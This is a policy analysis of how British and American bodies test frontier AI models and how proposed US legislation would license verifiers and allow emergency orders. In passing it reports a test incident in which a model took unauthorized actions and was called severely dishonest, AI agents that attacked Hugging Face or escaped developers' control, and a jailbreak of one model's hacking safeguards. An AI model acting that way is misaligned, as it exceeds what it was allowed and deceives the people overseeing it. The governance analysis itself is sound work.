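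*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which outsiders must be able to see what an organization did, and a competent body must be able to make it explain itself and impose consequences. The institute met the first condition fairly well by publishing its mistakes. MPs questioned its representatives in October, in the same session as developers and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). But a select committee can only criticize. Ministers can change the institute's leadership or budget, but they are also responsible for it and have reasons to defend it.

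In August the institute said it intended to have METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, review the incident, but the two were still settling the scope. In October the institute and Anthropic each published a further investigation on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which fits the institute's figures, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Each side accepted some blame, which makes both accounts more believable, but neither account was independent, because the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model.

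If the institute had also been able to fine Anthropic, its investigators would have had to decide how much of the fault lay with the model and how much with their own colleagues, who had left internet access open and set some faulty tasks. Anthropic's lawyers would have centered their defense on those errors. Expecting this, the institute's lawyers would probably have advised against publishing a list of mistakes within a week. An enforcer could still investigate itself honestly, but outsiders would have less reason to believe its findings, because admitting an error could make it lose a case.

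On the other hand, a body with legal powers usually faces more supervision than the institute does now. Companies can appeal against such a body's decisions, courts can demand its records, and a statute can require outside inspection of its work. Britain could introduce some of this supervision without giving the institute power over developers. For example, a law could require the institute to report serious testing accidents to an independent investigator with access to its records. The July incident is a better argument for that kind of supervision than for or against letting the institute issue fines.

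### The promised law

After winning the 2024 election, the Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, including oversight of frontier models and enforcement. The technology minister Feryal Clark said the government still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals and would hold a public consultation "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked a similar question about statutory powers that July, Clark stressed that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

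No bill followed. In the December 2025 debate, the MP who criticized the Online Safety Act also regretted that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament, and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which was mainly a way to help companies bring products to market. A minister told the Lords it would let businesses try out new products under controlled conditions, in AI and across the economy.

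Pressure grew after the summer's incidents. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Narayan promised £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a new team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but no law on frontier models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government announced further measures in October, including changes to legislation.

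The bill ministers now cite most often, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, had not passed by the end of November. It would set tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centers and managed IT providers. Organizations under these rules would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines. As the government describes it, the bill would do a good deal to protect potential victims of AI-enabled attacks. It would not give the institute a right to test models or give anyone the power to stop a release.

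The business committee said in its November report that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and the power to halt deployment. The committee said that the government, rather than testers, must decide how much danger the public should accept, using research to inform its decisions and answering to Parliament for them. Under that approach, a minister could hold the power to stop a model while the institute kept to testing and advice.

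Burnham took up several of the committee's themes on 30 November, calling for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked whether the companies would agree to this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the companies and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. In that day's announcement, however, the government only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

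## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: voluntary testing inside a department with powers

The American testing institute has no more legal power than the British one, but it is part of a department that has plenty. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, its name during most of the events described here) belongs to NIST, which writes technical standards and regulates almost nobody. NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are both part of the Commerce Department and answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS controls exports of sensitive technology and can penalize companies that sell it abroad without a license. In June 2026 Lutnick used BIS's powers to make Anthropic, one of CAISI's testing partners, cut off foreigners' access to two models three days after their release.

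### Agreements without a statute

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first voluntary access agreements with the center in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to the announcement of the new agreements, the two older ones now reflected the president's AI action plan and Lutnick's directives to the center. No law sets the terms of these agreements, so a secretary with new priorities can reopen them.

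When the administration dropped the word "safety" from the center's name in June 2025, Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The center kept testing. An advocacy page, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), reports that it has carried out more than forty evaluations.

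The center gets $10 million a year for this, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). BIS has $122 million a year for enforcement alone and has asked Congress for $301 million. The two budgets aren't directly comparable because BIS polices many kinds of exports, but the department has far more money for enforcing its rules than for testing AI models.

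### The order of 2 June

In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an executive order hours before its planned announcement, CyberScoop reported. The order would have given federal agencies 90 days to test new models before release. The much weaker version he signed on 2 June directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release. Developers and officials also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that operators of power grids, banks and other critical systems can fix weaknesses before the release. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

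The framework's classified tests, which the order calls benchmarking, are mainly the job of bodies other than the center. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for setting them up, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. By then, CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that by October CISA was missing from a new White House task force on AI security.

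Some of the order's caution was political, since parts of the industry feared delays, but the president also arguably lacked the legal power to go much further alone. An executive order is an instruction to officials. To put a duty on a private company, the president needs a power granted by Congress or, more rarely, one that comes directly from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress has never passed a law requiring developers to submit models for testing or authorizing an official to approve their release. On this argument, the president can ask or bargain for access, but a compulsory scheme needs an act of Congress.

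The weak point in the argument is that Congress has passed many other laws, and some can be interpreted broadly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to notify the government when they trained very large models, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defense. Export law could be another basis for imposing duties on developers. It lets Commerce require a license before certain technology reaches foreigners, and most leading AI companies have foreign customers and foreign staff.

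### Results the public can't see

On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center could keep testing and share its results inside government. The Journal's unnamed sources described a dispute within the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center already did.

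The instruction came amid worries that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Those worries are a good reason to withhold some details, because a thorough report on how a model breaks into networks may help someone who wants to do the same. They are a weaker reason to withhold everything, since the British institute tests many of the same models and still publishes general results.

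The administration then withheld the testing rules as well as the results. It finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. In November, Cairncross's former office still refused to release the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the center's reports had stopped, and the center was still not publishing in early November. Later that month, the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, became the cyber office's interim head, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead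 White House cyber office*. The center looks unlikely to resume open publication soon.

The center also lost its leaders. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. He was a former Anthropic researcher, Mitchell reports, and the company and the White House were already at odds over military uses of AI when he was hired. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The White House has lost some AI expertise too. By mid-June David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, and Sriram Krishnan and Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, were preparing to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

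The center therefore has very little formal independence. Officials can remove its director in a week, keep its reports secret and rewrite its agreements, and no statute prevents this. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that the center's new informal reporting line to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, though no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. Outsiders, however, no longer have any findings to compare with officials' statements.

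The center's staff still have the professional independence to run a test properly and report the result upward. But an official can ignore that result without anyone outside the government knowing. Publication used to make that harder, so the halt in publication matters more to the center's independence than the size of its budget or its position within the government.

### The letter to Anthropic

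On the same day as the Journal's report, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. This was the sudden cut-off that worried members of the House of Lords.

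BIS used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for something the general rules don't restrict. Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reported that BIS cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. It isn't settled whether export law reaches this far. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unclear whether a company has "exported" anything when someone abroad types a question into a model running in the United States and gets a reply.

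The technical concern behind the letter was narrower than its wording. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

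A senior administration official gave a different account of the dispute, telling Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the letter was partly a judgment of the company's conduct, and testing its model could not have shown whether that judgment was right.

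On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to go to approved organizations, after Lutnick decided there were adequate safeguards against "diversion risks" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

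### What part the testers played

CAISI's role is clearer at the end of this episode than at the beginning. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick wrote on X that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". So the department's testers helped decide when its enforcers could end their intervention. The public knows the center's verdict on the safeguards only through Anthropic, which built them, because the center is not allowed to publish its findings.

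The center's part in the original order is much less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government had tested the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had then approved the release. But at a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this job belonged elsewhere in the department and named the center, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say that the center had produced an evaluation recommending the order.

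Lutnick may have acted on Amazon's report, without waiting for the department's own testers or despite what they had found. The public record fits this explanation better than the alternative, that the center found something alarming and he acted on it. The order came three days after release, and Amazon had taken its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. If the center's findings did prompt the order, then tests that Anthropic had agreed to voluntarily supplied the grounds for withdrawing its product.

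Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the offices or contractors who had prepared them. Their letter of 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. A department that kept a clear, dated record of what its testers found could answer those questions quickly.

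### One secretary over both

Commerce formally separates testing from enforcement. The center evaluates models, BIS restricts exports, and each has its own staff. In June, both functions came together under Secretary Lutnick, who directs the center. He signed the order against Anthropic and decided when to lift it, using the center's tests as he did so. No published rule governs what the center may pass to BIS or what BIS may do with it. In practice, the department resembles the EU's combined body more than the British arrangement, but it lacks the EU's written sequence of steps.

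Supporters of combining testing and enforcement could say that the department worked as a safety authority should. A partner reported a weakness, the government stopped the product, the developer improved the safeguards, testers checked them, and the model went back on sale, all in less than three weeks. Kessler presented the episode as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

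The speed came partly from skipping review by other departments. An ordinary export license application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter needs no such review and that this one did not get it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. CyberScoop reported in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, was glad to see the controls lifted but called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

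Anthropic also had a particular reason to doubt the department's motives. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This doesn't prove that the June order was a reprisal. But because the order rests on unpublished evidence, it can't do much to dispel the suspicion, which will also fall on a tester inside the same department.

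The effect on developer candor is harder to judge, because Anthropic offered more access afterwards. It promised designated government partners earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working beside the testers. It also promised computing power for government research and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies had now seen that the bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer skipped the voluntary route, S&P Global reports. American testing is therefore voluntary, but developers who decline it risk restrictions on their models.

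A threat of this kind probably helps the government get access to models, but it may discourage companies from reporting problems. The June order began with a report of a jailbreak that Amazon did not have to look for or pass on. The next company to find a jailbreak in its own model, or in a partner's, will know that telling the government can take the product off the market worldwide by the end of the week. The company also cannot predict which findings will lead to such an order because, as Anthropic pointed out, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action.

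To fill the gap, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion, since other models could do the same. But the companies are writing the scale, and Lutnick doesn't have to use it.

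### The September accord

After a summer in which several AI agents escaped their developers' control, the administration again chose a voluntary measure. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had still not said how it would check that they kept their promises, according to ABC News.

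The center would be the obvious body to do the monitoring, since it already has agreements with five of the leading developers and staff who know how to test their claims. But it has no permanent director and can't publish what it finds, so even after a thorough check the public would have to rely on the administration's word. Commerce could still send another letter to a company that broke a promise, but it could do so without the accord and whether or not the company had kept its promises.

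Two weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to go beyond voluntary promises and adopt mandatory federal safety standards with independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously, including for the ability to escape from an isolated test environment. If the legal argument about presidential power is right, Congress would have to enact much of this, and some members have already proposed giving the center a statutory basis or a role in licensing.

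## Bills in the US Congress: who would test, license and give orders

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of one in June 2026 and introduced a narrower version in July. The June draft relied heavily on CAISI, but the July bill doesn't mention it. Trahan announced further changes in November.

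### June: a testing center that licenses auditors

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed the first statute for CAISI. The center would evaluate American and foreign models, write voluntary guidelines and advise the president and federal agencies. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, ten times the center's current budget. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical staff up to the vice president's salary. The statute would expire after three years.

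CAISI would also license private auditors called independent verification organizations. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire one if their annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework was good enough, then report to CAISI. CAISI could take away an auditor's license, but it could not fine a developer or order a change to a model. Instead, it would refer cases to the US attorney general, who could ask a court for an injunction or for penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue.

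The June draft kept testing separate from enforcement and linked them by referral. It also barred federal, state and local governments from using what a company shared with CAISI to regulate the activity the information was about, and barred CAISI from publishing the information without the company's consent.

The restriction could have undermined the referrals. It covers information that any organization able to develop or evaluate advanced AI provides as part of CAISI's listed duties. Those duties include receiving verifiers' reports and referring cases to the attorney general, and a licensed verifier is surely an organization able to evaluate advanced AI. A developer facing a lawsuit could therefore have argued that the government had no right to use the report behind it. The drafters probably meant to protect only what companies volunteer, and a court might have decided that suing a company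 is different from regulating it. But the developer's argument would have been a serious one, and it could have kept the government from using its best evidence, the verifier's report.

Few of those who wanted strong rules supported the draft. A House Democratic commission on AI refused to back it, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

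### July: an under secretary and emergency orders

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats altogether, introduced the next version in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). An incident involving OpenAI's models was in the news that week. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin said this was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Franklin liked that the bill covered only a handful of companies and left startups alone. Suhas Subramanyam called it imperfect but thought it could pass.

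CAISI's licensing role went to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and keep a register of large developers. CAISI could still test models by agreement, but it would have no part in the new system, and no federal body would have to test models.

The heaviest duties depend on a company's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both counted over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Only a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic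 risk. Reasonable experts could disagree about that even with the same test results.

The largest change is an emergency order that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model, including a developer's own internal use of it, if the secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

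A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement. Before issuing a final order, the secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods the secretary had published. If there were none, a written statement of facts and reasons would be enough. In Lutnick's dispute with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell what the department's testers had found. This bill would require the secretary to show the developer the information behind an order and to send Congress a copy of the order within three days. That would be an improvement, but it would not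 guarantee that anyone in government had tested the model.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June letter to Anthropic, which cited the danger of foreign military intelligence users. The department could have argued that this was an ordinary export concern. A future secretary who wanted to avoid the procedure would have a reason to describe the danger the same way.

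| | June draft | July bill (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI and licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers; no federal body has to test |
| Who sees the results | CAISI and state attorneys general who sign up; the public gets summaries | The under secretary, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who sign up; the public gets a redacted report |
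| Who can order a change | A court, at an attorney general's request | The commerce secretary in an emergency; otherwise a court |
| Who seeks penalties | The US attorney general and state attorneys general who sign up | The same |
| Money and staff | $100 million a year for three years, broad fees, special pay | No sum authorized, a fee for the register only, no special pay |

The ordinary penalty stayed at $1 million per violation per day. A single violation would have to continue for about two years to match the €600 million that the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

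### What a verifier could do about a weak safeguard

If a licensed verifier concludes, for example, that a developer's safeguards against hacking are too weak, it sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the under secretary has the developer's response and the verifier's opinion.

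Nobody in this process orders the developer to fix a fault that the verifier finds. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a deadline or lying, but lists no penalty for answering on time and honestly declining to follow the verifier's advice. The under secretary's rules might close part of this gap because they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase may refer to the verifiers themselves. If the verifier thinks the danger is imminent, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, and an emergency order becomes possible. The government could therefore halt a model in an emergency but would have much less power over a serious fault that was not yet urgent, and most of the faults testers find are probably of that kind.

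The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the prospect of a competitive market. Competition could produce better tests, but developers might also prefer the least demanding verifier. The bill tries to prevent this by licensing only verifiers that are independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. There is an exception if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so verifiers would have good reason to put their concerns in writing.

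Other parts of the bill reduce that pressure. People harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms would risk assessing a product that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But this much protection would leave the under secretary as almost the only check on careless verifiers, and the under secretary's office would need enough experts to detect poor work.

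Developers would have to report serious incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The under secretary would have to limit access to staff who need to know, but state attorneys general who sign up would also receive the reports and could sue over late ones. The July bill dropped the June draft's restriction on how the reports could be used, so developers would be reporting incidents to people who could penalize them. Compulsory reports depend less on goodwill than voluntary conversations do, but the company still decides how much to disclose beyond the required facts.

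### An office without a budget

The FRONTIER Act creates the under secretary in one line of its definitions. It authorizes no money for an office and includes no special power to hire or pay experts. The only fee it allows covers the cost of keeping the register. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

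Within 180 days, the office would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. It would also need secure channels for incident reports and for the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send, normally every three months. It would have to review every report a developer filed. CAISI already employs people who understand such reports, but the bill does not transfer them to the office or require the under secretary to consult them.

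Delays in licensing would weaken the law, because the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier, starting when the office first licenses a firm with room for a client. If the office licensed nobody, the requirement would never take effect. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and the office met its deadlines, companies might still have until the second half of 2028 to hire a verifier.

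Supporters of the July bill can reply that Congress often creates an office in one law and funds it in another. The $100 million in the June draft was not guaranteed either, since an authorization only permits a later spending bill to provide the money. But the June draft gave the committees that write spending bills a rough estimate of the cost, and it built on an existing center. The July bill gave more power to an official who would start with no staff.

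Outside groups mostly preferred the July version. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its auditing provisions and narrower override of state law, according to Capitol Releases. The override now covers state rules for developers on transparency, outside auditing and incident reports, and it no longer expires after three years. It would apply to laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States would lose these powers even if the new federal office were too weak to regulate in their place.

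The July bill also dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, workers who suffered retaliation would have gotten their jobs back and double their lost pay. The July bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a serious incident, but *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee who did so would have no protection against being fired for it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates the problem in objecting that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. Without protection against retaliation, the under secretary would depend even more on what companies and their paid verifiers chose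 to report.

### November: an office that could order corrections

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reports. The revisions would create an Office of AI Security that could order corrections.

This would fill the largest gap in the July bill. If a verifier found a weak safeguard and the developer refused to strengthen it, the office could require the repair without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent. Officials might be more willing to issue such an order than a suspension, because it would usually cost the developer much less. The plan is also closer to the EU's combined body, although private firms would still do much of the testing if the verifiers remain.

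The new power makes funding and staff more important. An official who only licenses verifiers can rely on their reports to some extent, but one who orders repairs needs in-house experts, as the EU's AI Office does. The final text will have to provide for these experts, from CAISI or elsewhere, or the office will end up ordering whatever the verifiers recommend.

### A board or a judge

Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, both Democrats, want an AI Safety Board. Developers would have to give the board access to a model 45 days before release. The board could set standards, and companies that broke them would face daily penalties. Schatz told Honolulu Civil Beat that Congress needs to act before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

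Of the American proposals, this one most resembles the EU's AI Office. It would also require developers to give the government access before release, which the EU law does not clearly do. The 45-day period is longer than the 30-day maximum in President Trump's voluntary framework. Because the board would both write the standards and see the models, it could discover that a standard had missed a danger and quickly revise the standard. It would also have to judge developers by its own standards, using information they had to hand over.

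Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objects that the bill gives the board too much authority and would prefer "independent judges" to decide. A judge has no safety program to defend or industry to promote, and cannot be dismissed by a president who dislikes the decision. But judges would hear evidence from government and developer experts rather than test models themselves, so Cruz's approach would still need a capable testing body with access to models, and it leaves open which body that should be.

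Anthropic made a similar choice in a draft bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, The Next Web reported, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state laws.

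In practice, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mostly in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the July bill, the secretary's order takes effect at once and the developer must then challenge it, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government wins in court. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the delay need not be long. But officials would need persuasive evidence on the first day, and they are unlikely to have it if the developer can refuse to let them test. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it lost two models to a government letter in June. That experience may have given it some insight into arbitrary power, but its proposed rule would also protect it when the government was right.

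### Testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would move testing from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in the department's testing program. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

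The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings, very large computers and scientists who are used to secret work. These are advantages for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but they matter less for checking whether a company told the truth about its safety framework, which takes investigators and lawyers. The plan would also leave CAISI's relationships with developers in one department and the legal power to demand tests in another.

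A separate House Science Committee bill would write CAISI into law. That would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the center or replace its mission, though protecting its director or its right to publish would require specific provisions. A statute need not make the center a regulator. The June draft, for example, gave CAISI a statutory basis and a large budget but no power to punish developers.

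Senate negotiators have also worked on a broader deal. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions even where no detailed rule exists, so someone would have to decide after each accident whether the company's precautions had been reasonable.

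In a letter dated 16 September and published by ARI (2026), safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The groups did not ask for one body to handle both testing and enforcement, and most of the bills could provide the standards and audits whether or not they combined the two. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline.

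### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action by early September. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would amend the bill and vote on it in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In late November, Trahan had not yet published the revised text.

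Very little time is left to pass any of these bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the bills will have to start again in committee.

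## Aviation: confidential safety reports kept apart from enforcement

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have stopped officials from using what companies told CAISI to regulate them. American aviation has had a similar restriction since the 1970s. A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, may not use the report against the pilot. Several recent proposals for reporting AI incidents use this arrangement as a model.

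### A warning that reached one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport in a storm, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the FAA. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, recalls in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

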